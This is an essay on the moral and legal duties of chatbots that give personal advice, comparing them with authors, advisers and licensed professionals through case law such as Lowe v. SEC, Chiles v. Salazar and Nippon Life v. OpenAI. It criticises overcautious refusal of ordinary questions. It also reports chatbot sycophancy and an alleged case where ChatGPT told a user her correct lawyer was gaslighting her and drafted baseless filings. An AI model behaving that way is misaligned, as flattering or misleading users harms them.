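Mill writes elsewhere in his book that the experience other people offer a man may be "correct, but unsuitable to him", because it comes from ordinary circumstances and his may be unusual. Each adult therefore has to work out which parts of it apply to his own life. An author who writes that hot rice soothes cold feet leaves that judgement to the reader, while an adviser who tells one man to put hot rice on his feet has made it for him, or appears to have.

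The case for expecting more of advisers than of authors rests on four claims. An adviser knows things about the person asking that an author doesn't know about any particular reader. The adviser can therefore foresee harm that the author can't. An adviser who doesn't know enough can ask before answering. An adviser also invites the person's trust. If all four are true, an adviser owes the person an answer that takes account of their situation, while an author owes readers only honest and competent writing.

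The claim about knowledge holds for doctors but not for strangers met on a forest path. Whether it holds for a chatbot depends on what the user has typed or the system has stored.

The claim about foresight is wrong as it stands. People are usually to blame only for harm they could have expected, and an author can often expect more harm than an adviser can. Suppose one adult in 200 has feet too numb to feel a burn. An author who recommends hot rice to 100,000 readers should expect about 500 of them to be in danger. An adviser talking to a man who has said nothing about his health should expect only a 1 in 200 chance that he is one of these people.

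When the man mentions his neuropathy, the adviser learns who is in danger and can change the advice for him alone, while the author can only warn everyone. One warning about numb feet takes one line, but a book that warned about every rare condition would be unreadable. So an adviser's foresight matters because the adviser can act on it easily, without making the advice worse for anybody else.

Being able to ask questions is an advantage over print only if the adviser knows what to ask. In the Oxford trial, the models often failed to prompt users for the necessary facts.

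### Being told something

Readers trust authors too, so the claim about trust needs more explanation. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), the philosopher Edward Hinchman distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it where they can hear. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon. If he disregards her word for some reason other than doubting her watch, he slights her. If he had only overheard her telling somebody else, he could disregard it without slighting anyone.

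Hinchman's explanation is that telling people something invites them to trust you. A speaker who does this shares responsibility for what the listener comes to believe. If the listener asks for a reason and the speaker has none, the listener can complain of having been misled, though an eavesdropper could not.

Speakers can avoid taking on this responsibility. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother. If he tells her so, they will quarrel, so he wonders aloud whether some of her remarks were cruel and lets her overhear. A speaker can also decline the responsibility openly, by saying "don't take my word for it" and naming a book where the listener can look it up. The speaker still asserts the claim but doesn't ask the listener to take it on trust.

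Richard Moran takes a similar view in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, which distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A speaker freely takes responsibility for the truth of what they say, and this gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence, such as a thermometer reading, would.

Neither account's distinction matches the one between conversation and print. Hinchman mentions in a footnote that a writer can tell something to the readers of a particular journal, and a field guide's author surely invites every buyer to trust it.

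Hinchman's companion paper, *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), comes closer to finding a difference. In the kind of advice it analyses, the adviser speaks out of care for the other person. Trusting such advice is reasonable unless there is evidence that the adviser doesn't care or can't judge what would be good for that person. Parents of grown-up children, for instance, often care a great deal but are bad judges of what would be good for them. If someone who hardly knows you gives advice that presumes close knowledge of your daily routine, the advice itself shows that you shouldn't trust them.

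Hinchman also describes a local eccentric who spent weekend afternoons on a park bench under a sign reading "Free Advice", and notes that being too willing to advise usually counts against an adviser. A chatbot is at least as willing, since it will advise anyone at any hour on nearly any subject. But it can also mention the user's job, children and medical history, as a close friend might, and so seem to know the user in a way the man on the bench plainly does not.

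### A listener responsible for his own beliefs

T. M. Scanlon's 1972 article "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" supports the other side. Scanlon argued from the autonomy of listeners, by which he meant that they are responsible for what they believe. A government that regards its citizens as autonomous can't justify restricting speech on the ground that it would give them false beliefs.

Scanlon also distinguished between giving people reasons and giving them means. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this means the state may punish speech that orders, threatens or rewards people, or gives them new means, but not speech that only persuades or enlightens them. On this view, someone who convinces a friend that robbing a bank is a good idea is in a different position from the getaway driver. The notes raise the question of whether the adviser is less responsible for the robbery.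 It is hard to be sure, particularly if the friend would never have thought of it alone.

A chatbot that tells a forager a mushroom is edible gives him a reason to eat it but no new means of doing so. Scanlon's early theory therefore protects the answer, even if it is wrong. The theory would give less protection to accurate instructions for committing a crime, because they provide the means to commit it. This is why defenders of parity can accept liability for coaching a robber but reject it for bad advice.

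However, the theory concerns what a government may restrict, and a person can behave badly in ways a government shouldn't restrict. The listener's responsibility for his belief also doesn't mean the speaker has none. In Hinchman's account, the speaker takes on part of the responsibility and the listener keeps the rest.

Scanlon no longer accepts the early theory. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he calls his appeal to autonomy a mistake and "implausibly broad", and asks, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" One of his objections is that the word has too many meanings, including freedom from interference and being in a good position to make up one's mind. A sycophantic chatbot may leave a user in a much worse position to make up their mind without interfering with them at all.

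He now starts from people's interests in expressing themselves, in having access to information and opinions, and in living in a society where others can do both. He keeps the old principle for political discussion, because citizens need to make up their own minds and a government with the power to restrict political falsehoods would threaten their ability to do so. A law against false advertising may be acceptable if it doesn't threaten these interests, and it may even promote them.

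By this test, a wrong answer about a mushroom is much more like a false advertisement than a political opinion. Advice about whether to leave a marriage or a church is closer to politics, since Scanlon includes deciding how to conduct our private lives among the interests that free speech protects. All of this is equally true of books, so although his later view is a reason to treat advice about mushrooms differently from advice about marriage, it supports treating chatbots differently from books only if a rule about personal answers would threaten people's interests less than a rule about print. Sometimes it would. For example, a rule that developers must make their chatbots take account of a user's numb feet would still let everyone read whatever they liked about hot rice.

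Godfrey-Smith (2026) still uses Scanlon's early argument to support wide tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon still considers autonomy theories better than their main rivals, which base free speech on democracy.

### Four test cases

To find out which differences matter morally, we can vary them one at a time.

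A man writes to a newspaper columnist that his feet are always cold and that neuropathy has numbed them. She prints a shortened letter that leaves out the neuropathy, and recommends warming the feet with hot rice. He burns himself, and so does a subscriber with numb feet who never wrote in. Both can complain that the columnist was careless, but only the letter-writer can add that she ignored what he had told her. His complaint is stronger even though both men read the same published advice, so the difference can't depend on the medium.

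**A book happens to describe you exactly.** A widowed bus driver of 61 with two daughters and cold, numb feet opens a self-help book and finds a character just like him, who warms her feet with hot rice. He may feel that the book is about him, but the author invented the character and didn't know that he existed, so she owes him no more than she owes her other readers. If she had written the book specifically for people with neuropathy, she would have known the most important fact about nearly all her readers, and recommending hot rice would have been about as bad as the columnist's answer. Authors can therefore have some of an adviser's obligations to a whole group.

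A field guide wrongly states that a certain mushroom is edible. One friend tells a forager, "The guide says it's edible." Another, who has read the same page, says, "You can eat that." Hinchman suggests in *Advising as Inviting to Trust* that someone who passes on another person's word may be asking to be trusted only about what that person believes. The first friend is responsible for quoting the guide correctly. The second has vouched for the mushroom's safety and bears more responsibility if the forager is poisoned.

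Duncan (2025) observes in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that we often expect friends to give advice that would be out of place from an acquaintance. So even for a friend who only quotes the guide, accuracy isn't enough if they can see that the base of the stem is missing. A chatbot usually resembles the friend who says "You can eat that", because it has learned from many sources and often names none of them. A citation makes it more like the friend who quotes, but can also make people quicker to accept a wrong answer, as happened in the experiment with physicians.

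Imagine a library that holds every answer a chatbot would ever give, already printed, with one page for each possible conversation. If the answer to a single question depended on 20 yes-or-no facts about the user, that question alone would need 2²⁰ pages, or about a million. Every page would be fixed in advance and open to anyone, so the library would clearly count as published advice.

A visitor who searches a library's shelves alone will probably never find the right page, and if he picks a wrong one, nobody has advised him. But suppose the library has a machine that records everything he says about himself and hands him the matching page. To him, this is no different from using a chatbot. If he mentions his numb feet and the page recommends hot rice, it doesn't help him that the page was printed ten years earlier. What matters morally is that the library's owners built something to choose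 advice for him based on what he disclosed, whether or not the words existed before he asked.

The same is true of a printed flow chart that sends readers with numb feet to a page about hot rice. The person who drew it has done a little of what an adviser does and is responsible for that part.

In these cases, the stronger obligation arises when a source undertakes to work out what general knowledge means for a particular person, or for people known to share a particular condition. Mill left this job to the reader. Trust matters because people who believe someone else has done the job are likely to stop doing it themselves. The stronger obligation does not depend on the advice's format, when it was written, or whether it happens to fit the reader.

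A chatbot doesn't always do this job. Someone who asks what neuropathy is gets an answer much like an encyclopedia entry, and the parity argument seems right in that case. But two messages later, the same user might ask for advice about his own feet.

### When no person knows the conversation

In a consultation, the same doctor hears about the numb feet and gives the advice. When a chatbot gives the advice, the developer's employees have never heard of the man, and the software that received his message isn't a person he can hold to account. So it is unclear who, if anyone, has taken on an adviser's obligations.

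If Moran is right that telling requires a speaker who freely assumes responsibility, and a chatbot can't do that, then nobody has told the user anything. He has a piece of evidence, like a thermometer reading, and should treat it as such. But if a carelessly calibrated thermometer shows a normal temperature while a child has a dangerous fever, its maker is at fault even though the maker never told the parents anything. Similarly, the chatbot's user may have no broken trust to complain about, but someone may still have built the chatbot badly.

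Another answer is that the user is responsible, because he asked the question, saw a notice that AI makes mistakes and decided to follow the advice anyway. This is close to Scanlon's early view of listeners. It is fair to a user who lies about his symptoms or ignores a specific warning, but much less fair to one who described his condition honestly and received an answer that began by mentioning it. He had no way of knowing that the advice ignored what he had said.

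On a third view, the developer is responsible for how it designed the system. It can't know this man, but it can find out how its chatbot answers people like him. Suppose it tests the chatbot on 1,000 differently worded questions about cold feet that all mention numbness, and 30 of the answers recommend hot rice. If 10,000 people with numb feet then ask similar questions, the developer should expect about 300 of them to get the dangerous answer. It now knows about its users roughly what the neuropathy book's author knows about her readers. A developer that never ran the test can't plead ignorance if the danger was serious and the test was easy to run.

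No developer can check all of the million possible combinations of facts behind a single question, and even a careful one will miss some rare mistakes. The developer's responsibility is to look where serious harm is likely and correct what it finds.

The developer and the user can also both be responsible. Blaming one doesn't make the other less responsible, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because someone else planned the robbery. This is the most plausible answer in many cases, as long as it is clear what each is responsible for. The user answers for what he knew and chose to do, and the developer for how the system handles what the user disclosed. If the user was honest and sensible and the developer took reasonable care, a rare mistake may be nobody's fault, though someone must still decide who should bear the loss.

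### Asking, remembering and using

Suppose a chatbot asks a user whether he has any health conditions, he mentions his neuropathy, and it recommends hot rice anyway. This seems worse than the same advice from a chatbot that never asked. The question gave him reason to expect the advice to depend on his reply, so he had less reason to check whether hot rice was safe for him. A doctor who takes a patient's history and then ignores it lets the patient down in the same way. A developer that designs a chatbot to collect facts to improve its advice should therefore make sure it uses them.

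It is harder to say what a chatbot should do with facts it has stored. Suppose the man mentioned his neuropathy in March, while asking about shoes, and asks in November how to warm cold feet. We might forgive a friend for forgetting, but a developer that advertises its product's memory has less of an excuse, since users may reasonably assume they needn't repeat themselves.

But a chatbot that used everything it had stored would cause other problems. The man may be asking on behalf of his daughter, his condition may have changed, or he may not want a remark about shoes in every later conversation. Memory can also make the advice worse, as when memory profiles made several models more sycophantic. The duty should therefore cover only facts that change which advice is safe or correct. If the chatbot can't tell whether an old fact still applies, it can mention the numb feet and ask whether the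 question is about him.

An adviser doesn't meet the duty by mentioning a fact about the user without using it in the advice. Doing this with a user's salary, as in OpenAI's launch example, does little harm, but doing it with a user's report of numb feet would be dangerous.

If this duty comes from undertaking to apply advice to someone's case, a developer can't avoid it by building a chatbot that never asks anything, because nobody can apply advice properly without the facts. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies can't plead that the patient never mentioned one. If the duty came only from asking, it would reward developers whose chatbots never ask. A developer could still avoid the duty by really limiting its chatbot to general information and making that clear to users. The chatbot would then be much more like a book and would deserve to be treated more like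 one.

### When caution wrongs someone

Critics of such duties expect them to produce chatbots that refuse hard questions and end every answer by recommending a doctor. Defenders of parity usually blame the threat of lawsuits for this, but a sincere wish to avoid harm could make a developer just as cautious. Mill would object whatever the motive, because he held that adults are entitled to interpret experience for themselves and that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. A chatbot treats users like children when it withholds ordinary facts in case they misuse them.

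Refusing to answer can also wrong the person who asked. An author who leaves liver disease out of a book about mushrooms has wronged nobody in particular, but a doctor who knows the safe dose of a medicine and keeps quiet to avoid blame has failed the patient who asked about it. Duncan observes that we often expect friends to advise us, and if so, a friend who sees a danger and says nothing has let us down. The features that make an adviser's mistakes worse than an author's also make an adviser's silence worse. The adviser knows what this person needs, can foresee what may happen without an answer, and has invited the person to rely on them. If chatbots have an adviser's duties, then refusing to answer can breach those duties.

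A chatbot can meet these duties without excessive caution. Suppose 10,000 people ask one how to warm their feet, and 50 of them have feet too numb to feel a burn. Refusing everyone denies 9,950 people a harmless tip, and protects the other 50 only if they don't try something just as dangerous instead. A warning in every answer is better, although many people will skip it. Asking "Can you feel heat normally in your feet?" takes everyone a few seconds and lets the chatbot give those 50 different advice. But a chatbot that asked 20 questions before every tip would be useless, so it should ask only when the harm could be serious and the reply would change the advice.

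A duty to give suitable advice also doesn't imply a duty to stop people from taking risks. If an adviser has truthfully told a forager that a certain species gives some people stomach pains, and he still wants to cook it, the adviser has done enough. This isn't as clear when the user is a child or is in a suicidal crisis. Mill claimed the freedom to take such risks only for people whose faculties have matured.

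A chatbot that can't identify a mushroom from a photo can still say which species the photo suggests and refer the user to a local expert, like Hinchman's speaker who says "don't take my word for it". This is better than guessing or refusing, because the user gets the information and knows not to rely on the chatbot for the identification. A permanent notice at the bottom of the screen is a poor substitute, because the answer above it may still begin "Since you have neuropathy", and such personal wording encourages the user to trust the answer.

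## How licensing law separates advice from publication

American licensing law has long drawn a distinction close to the moral one. Anyone may publish a book about wills, medicine or the stock market, but someone who advises a particular client on their own will, illness or savings may need a licence. If a chatbot's personal answers count as that kind of advice, the comparison with books is harder to defend, because a person without a licence could not lawfully give the same answers.

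Licensing laws also differ from a lawsuit like the one over the mushroom encyclopedia in that the state doesn't have to show that the advice was wrong or that it hurt anyone. An unlicensed person who gives a client legal advice breaks the law even if the advice is excellent.

### A book about probate and a newsletter about shares

Norman Dacey was an estate planner, not a lawyer. His bestseller *How to Avoid Probate!* explained how to use trusts to keep an estate out of probate, the court process for settling a dead person's affairs. It included forms and instructions for filling them in. A New York lawyers' association accused him of practising law without a licence, and the lower courts agreed.

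New York's highest court reversed the lower courts in 1967, adopting a dissenting opinion from the court below. Dacey had sold his book to the general public and had no personal contact with any reader. A reader might treat the book as the solution to their problem, but that didn't make Dacey their lawyer. On this view, the essence of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation".

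Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advice company until 1981, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, revoked its registration. Lowe had several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept recommending particular investments in newsletters he sold, one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him. An appeals court sided with the SEC and compared Lowe to a disbarred lawyer selling legal advice.

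The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Five justices decided the case under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, without ruling on the Constitution. They concluded that Congress had meant to regulate people who give advice attuned to a client's concerns, in speech or in writing, and had exempted genuine publications for the general public. In their view, personal communications carry dangers of fraud and overreaching that publications on the open market do not. A private chat with a chatbot lacks the protection that an open market of readers provides.

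Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. The trial judge let him keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. Lowe did not contest the hotline ban in the Supreme Court, so he could publish general advice to thousands of readers but still couldn't advise individual callers about their own investments.

An investment counsellor had made much the same distinction at the Senate hearings on the Act. The witness said that without judgement about each client's circumstances, the profession would have nothing to sell "that could not be bought in almost any bookstore".

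Justice Byron White, joined by two other justices, thought that the Act did cover newsletters, but that using it to stop Lowe from publishing violated the First Amendment. To explain why the government may still license lawyers, whose work consists almost entirely of words, he reasoned that someone practises a profession when they take a client's affairs "personally in hand" and purport to exercise judgement for that client based on the client's own needs and circumstances. Their words are then incidental to the work, as offer and acceptance are to a contract, so a general licensing requirement raises no free-speech problem. White thought that without this personal connection, a licensing law restricts publishing itself.

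White's wording covers advisers who only purport to exercise such judgement. A chatbot that begins "Since you have neuropathy" and then recommends hot rice arguably meets that part of the test. It is less clear whether software takes anyone's affairs in hand, since White had in mind an adviser directly acquainted with the client's circumstances.

### Columns, legal forms and trading signals

Later cases involved advice that was neither a book for everyone nor a meeting with a client.

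In *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), a federal judge treated a newspaper columnist as a publisher even though he was answering one family's letter. John Rosemond, who held a psychology licence in North Carolina, had told parents to take away their underachieving teenage son's electronic devices and driving privileges until his grades improved. After a Kentucky newspaper printed the column, Kentucky officials told Rosemond that this was unlicensed psychological practice because he had no licence there. The judge ruled for Rosemond because he had never met the family, had no professional relationship with them, and had given his answer in a newspaper that anyone could read.

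The program Quicken Family Lawyer asked users questions and assembled documents such as wills and leases from their answers. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas held that selling it was unauthorised legal practice. The judge reasoned that the program went beyond a book of forms because it adapted each document to the user's answers. The judge also objected that the packaging, which mentioned legal experts and promised documents tailored to the user's situation, gave the product an "air of reliability". The disclaimer didn't remove that impression, partly because it appeared only the first time someone used the program.

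Texas legislators overturned the result within months. The judge had found the product's disclaimer inadequate, but under the new statute, selling books, forms or software isn't legal practice if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then vacated the judge's ruling.

*In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Users typed in their financial details, and the software determined where each item belonged, selected which property to claim as exempt from creditors, and supplied the legal citations. The operator also advertised that its system knew the law. The Ninth Circuit held that the operator had practised law without a licence by offering "personalized—albeit automated—counsel", even though no human had looked at the customer's case. The court limited its holding to these facts and left open whether other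 programs would count.

In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), another appeals court considered software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to obey the signals without second-guessing them. Although the signals were not tailored to anyone's finances, the court held that the First Amendment did not protect them, because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically. The government could therefore require the sellers to register as trading advisers.

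| Case | What the customer or reader got | Fitted to one person? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dacey (1967) | A book with blank forms | No | Publication |
| Lowe (1985) | A newsletter | No | Publication |
| Quicken Family Lawyer (1999) | Documents built from the user's answers | Yes | Legal practice, until the statute changed |
| Vartuli (2000) | Signals to buy or sell | No | Sellers had to register |
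| Reynoso (2007) | Completed bankruptcy papers | Yes | Legal practice |
| Rosemond (2015) | A printed reply to a letter | Yes, as far as the letter allowed | Publication |

Tailoring explains most of these results, but not those in Rosemond or Vartuli. The courts also considered whether the public could read the advice, whether the seller claimed expertise, and whether the recipient was meant to think about the advice. A chatbot that privately gives a user tailored advice about their own bankruptcy resembles the bankruptcy website. But it can explain its reasons and respond to doubts, so it is less like the trading software, unless the user simply does whatever it recommends.

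### When a therapist's talk is protected speech

The Supreme Court has since weakened the constitutional basis for this distinction. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California defended a law that required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to give clients certain notices. It argued that speech by licensed professionals deserves less protection than other speech. The Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate category, but accepted that states may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and may regulate professional conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally. For example, a doctor must explain an operation's risks because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault.

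The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) extended this reasoning to counselling, one of the most personal kinds of advice. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Counsellors who broke it could face a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. The lower courts had classified the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied the most lenient constitutional test.

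On 31 March 2026, the Court ruled eight to one for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her words did not become conduct just because Colorado called them a treatment. As applied to her, the law restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let her express one view to a client but not the opposite one. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

Chiles listens to each client's goals before choosing how to help, so she takes clients' affairs personally in hand about as fully as anyone could. If what she tells them is protected speech, a state can't avoid the First Amendment merely by showing that a chatbot tailors its answers. Developers would still have to show that a chatbot's output counts as speech, or that users have a right to receive it.

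But the ruling is narrower than that might suggest. White's test was about who may practise a profession, whereas Colorado was dictating what a licensed counsellor could say. Gorsuch observed that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications people need before practising. He added that this doesn't automatically entitle a state to dictate practitioners' point of view, but he didn't say that unqualified people have a right to practise.

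Gorsuch also distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a professional's breach of duty caused an injury. He wrote that such demanding requirements may leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech. Colorado's law had no such requirements and punished a counsellor for expressing the view itself. This passage helps people who want to sue over harmful chatbot advice, because it suggests a claim based on a proven injury is easier to defend under the First Amendment than an advance ban. But Gorsuch was explaining why malpractice was a poor analogy for Colorado's law, and he didn't decide how the First Amendment applies to every malpractice claim.

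### The question the justices left open

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that restrict speech on a subject regardless of the view expressed. She thought that a law restricting some kind of talk in doctors' offices in this way might pose little risk of censorship, so the strictest test might be unnecessary. She left the question for a later case.

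Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, doubted that many neutral medical rules of this kind exist. Medicine depends on standards of care, under which some advice is acceptable and the opposite advice is not. A state can forbid a doctor to encourage a patient's suicide, or a dietitian to tell someone with anorexia to eat less, while allowing the opposite advice. Patients also consult professionals because they can't evaluate competing treatments themselves. Jackson noted that courts have long held doctors liable for harmful words as well as harmful operations, and she feared that the ruling might make treatment by speech "effectively unregulatable".

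Gorsuch replied that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and that under Jackson's approach a state in that era could have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients. This is a strong argument against letting states enforce whatever most experts currently believe. It is less persuasive for advice about which mushrooms are poisonous, but the Court did not offer a way to separate settled facts from contested treatments.

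Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts a spate of challenges to limits on what professionals may tell patients and clients. AI companies could bring some of them. The ruling also gives legislators an awkward choice. A law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm is narrow and targets a serious danger, but on Jackson's reasoning it restricts one viewpoint. A law that forbids chatbots to provide any therapy would block far more conversations that help people, but it may fit Kagan's exception better because it treats all viewpoints alike. A state could defend the narrower law by arguing that encouraging self-harm is closely tied to assisting suicide, which is a crime in most states. Gorsuch accepted that kind of argument in principle.

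### The insurer that sued OpenAI

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is an early case on whether a chatbot's developer can be liable for practising law. All the facts given here come from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed in a Chicago federal court in March, and no court has yet tested its claims about ChatGPT.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it further. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which the insurer says ChatGPT drafted. The judge refused, because second thoughts about a settlement are not a valid reason to reopen a lawsuit. She filed dozens of other documents before and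 after that ruling, both in this case and in a second lawsuit, and at least one cited a court decision that doesn't exist.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that the insurer should blame the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026).

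Kalish argues that a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have been practising law illegally. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not act as their lawyer. Illinois courts define legal practice to include preparing court papers and giving clients any advice on legal matters. ChatGPT allegedly did both for one person's case, which would count as practising law under the reasoning in Dacey's case.

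Illinois also has a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the more obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied on an older statute about unlicensed individuals. The judge could therefore rule for OpenAI because the older statute doesn't cover software, without deciding whether a company may offer legal advice through a chatbot.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract, because it only predicts a suitable sequence of words. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, but the two positions are compatible, since a tool can do useful legal work without intending anything. Lack of intent is a better answer to the interference claim than to the licensing claim, because the licensing statute, as quoted in the complaint, forbids unlicensed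 practice and doesn't mention intent.

A different weakness in Nippon Life's case is that the company never received the advice. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court explained that limits on legal representation protect the client from the mistakes of "pretenders". Dela Torre hasn't asked for that protection, and in one of her filings she described ChatGPT as a tool designed to help people like her. Opponents do suffer when someone files dozens of baseless motions, but courts can deal with that in other ways, such as penalising the person who files them.

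The First Amendment might also protect OpenAI. A rule about who may practise law doesn't favour one viewpoint, so a court would have to address the question that Kagan left open. OpenAI would probably find the drafted motions hardest to defend, because a document filed in court starts a legal process, whereas telling someone that her lawyer has manipulated her is only speech.

### Bans on unlicensed chatbots

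As introduced in 2025, New York Senate bill S7263 would make a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave a substantive answer that would be a crime of unlicensed practice if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine and several other professions, and users could sue for damages. Operators could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

The bill gives chatbots a kind of equal treatment, but with unlicensed humans rather than books. Critics object that the boundaries of these professions are vague even for humans, and that a cautious operator would block ordinary questions about leases, medicines and benefits. The bill's supporters present it as a rule against chatbots that impersonate professionals, but a chatbot can give a substantive answer without impersonating anyone. A rule against chatbots claiming licences they don't have would be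 easier to defend, and even Barthold, a leading defender of free speech for AI, accepts such a rule.

Some states have already regulated AI therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for administrative tasks. The law exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, which preserves the older distinction between publication and advice. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI as capable of providing professional mental health care. Utah is less strict. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts how they advertise and share users' data.

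*Chiles* makes the Illinois law harder to assess. The law is neutral between treatments and regulates who may practise, and both points help the state. But Gorsuch pointed out that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, which weakens any claim that states have a long tradition of regulating them. Jackson traces American medical licensing back to 1639, so a ban on AI therapy may be easier to challenge than a ban on AI medicine.

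OpenAI's rules contain the same distinction. In October 2025, its usage policy prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. News outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, but OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Nippon Life cites the policy change in its complaint and says OpenAI's terms did not previously prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice.

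The wording makes most sense for a business that uses OpenAI's models to advise customers, and it fits ordinary conversations badly. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own settlement isn't advising anyone, so any tailoring comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI can't prevent that by prohibiting users from providing tailored advice.

### The European test for financial advice

European financial law defines the boundary more precisely. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main rules on investment services, a firm gives investment advice when it makes a "personal recommendation" to a client about a particular transaction, such as buying a certain fund. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on the client's circumstances, unless the firm issues it exclusively to the public.

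A recommendation is personal if it is either presented as suitable for the client or based on the client's circumstances, so advice that only appears to fit the client can still count. Suppose an automated service writes "Since you retire next year, this bond fund is right for you", but would have recommended the same fund to a student. The recommendation is still personal because the service presented it as suitable. If the service had used the client's age without mentioning it, the recommendation would be personal because it was based on the client's circumstances. An explanation of what a bond fund is would meet neither condition.

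A firm that gives such advice normally needs authorisation and must check that the recommendation suits the client. Under the rules, using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for that check. The check gives the client more protection than a licence requirement alone would.

The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer may never have intended to provide investment services, and lawyers can dispute whether its users are clients in the relevant sense. The test also works well partly because financial regulators can look for a specific transaction. Advice about whether to leave a husband or confront a brother isn't tied to such a transaction, and few people would want a regulator to authorise it. Still, American legislators could borrow the distinction between general information and a recommendation presented as suitable for one person, although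 any resulting restriction on speech would have to comply with the First Amendment.

### People with no lawyer or doctor to ask

Licensing protects people from incompetent advisers, but it also limits the number of advisers and tends to raise their prices. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little or no legal help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A law that reserves personal advice for lawyers does little for someone who can't afford one. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, which suggests that many of these people think a chatbot is better than no help.

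America has not always restricted legal advice to licensed professionals. Kalish reports that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter. Later in the century, corporations took on more legal work and became powerful new competitors to lawyers. Licensing rules can therefore serve lawyers' interests as well as their clients', which is a reason to ask for evidence when a profession says that chatbots endanger the public.

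Published guides can't fully replace a professional either. A woman facing eviction may find a clear explanation of housing law and still not know which deadline applies to her. A chatbot that reads her eviction notice and identifies the deadline correctly could save her home. A strict ban on tailored advice would allow it to explain deadlines only in general terms, even though she needs help applying the rule to her own notice.

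But access to a chatbot is of little benefit if its answer is wrong. If it gives her the wrong deadline, she may lose a case she would have won by queueing at a free legal clinic. People without an adviser may also have nobody to check the answer. The argument for access is strongest where a chatbot is reasonably accurate and no better help is available, and a developer should have evidence of accuracy before relying on that argument.

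Dela Torre already had a lawyer, and his advice was right. On Nippon Life's account, the chatbot persuaded her to give up good advice for bad, rather than filling a gap in her access to justice. A ban on unlicensed legal advice would have applied equally to her case and to that of the woman facing eviction, whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong, because licensing laws restrict who may give advice regardless of its quality.

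## When advice injures someone

In an injury lawsuit, unlike a licensing case, someone has already been harmed. The injured person or a bereaved family must link that harm to something the developer did, and what they have to prove depends on how the court classifies the chatbot's answer. Lawyers have described harmful answers as protected speech, the output of a defective product, or careless statements, often in the same case.

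| Description of the answer | What the claimant must show | Where conversation and tailoring matter |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | That the First Amendment doesn't cover the answer, or that the claim is compatible with it | Whether the chatbot gave general information or encouraged one person's known plan |
| Output of a defective product | That the chatbot is a product, that it has a defect, and that the defect caused the injury | Whether the defect is in features such as memory and flattery, or only in the words |
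| Careless statement | A duty of care, a breach, reliance on the statement and resulting harm | What the person disclosed, and what the company invited them to rely on |

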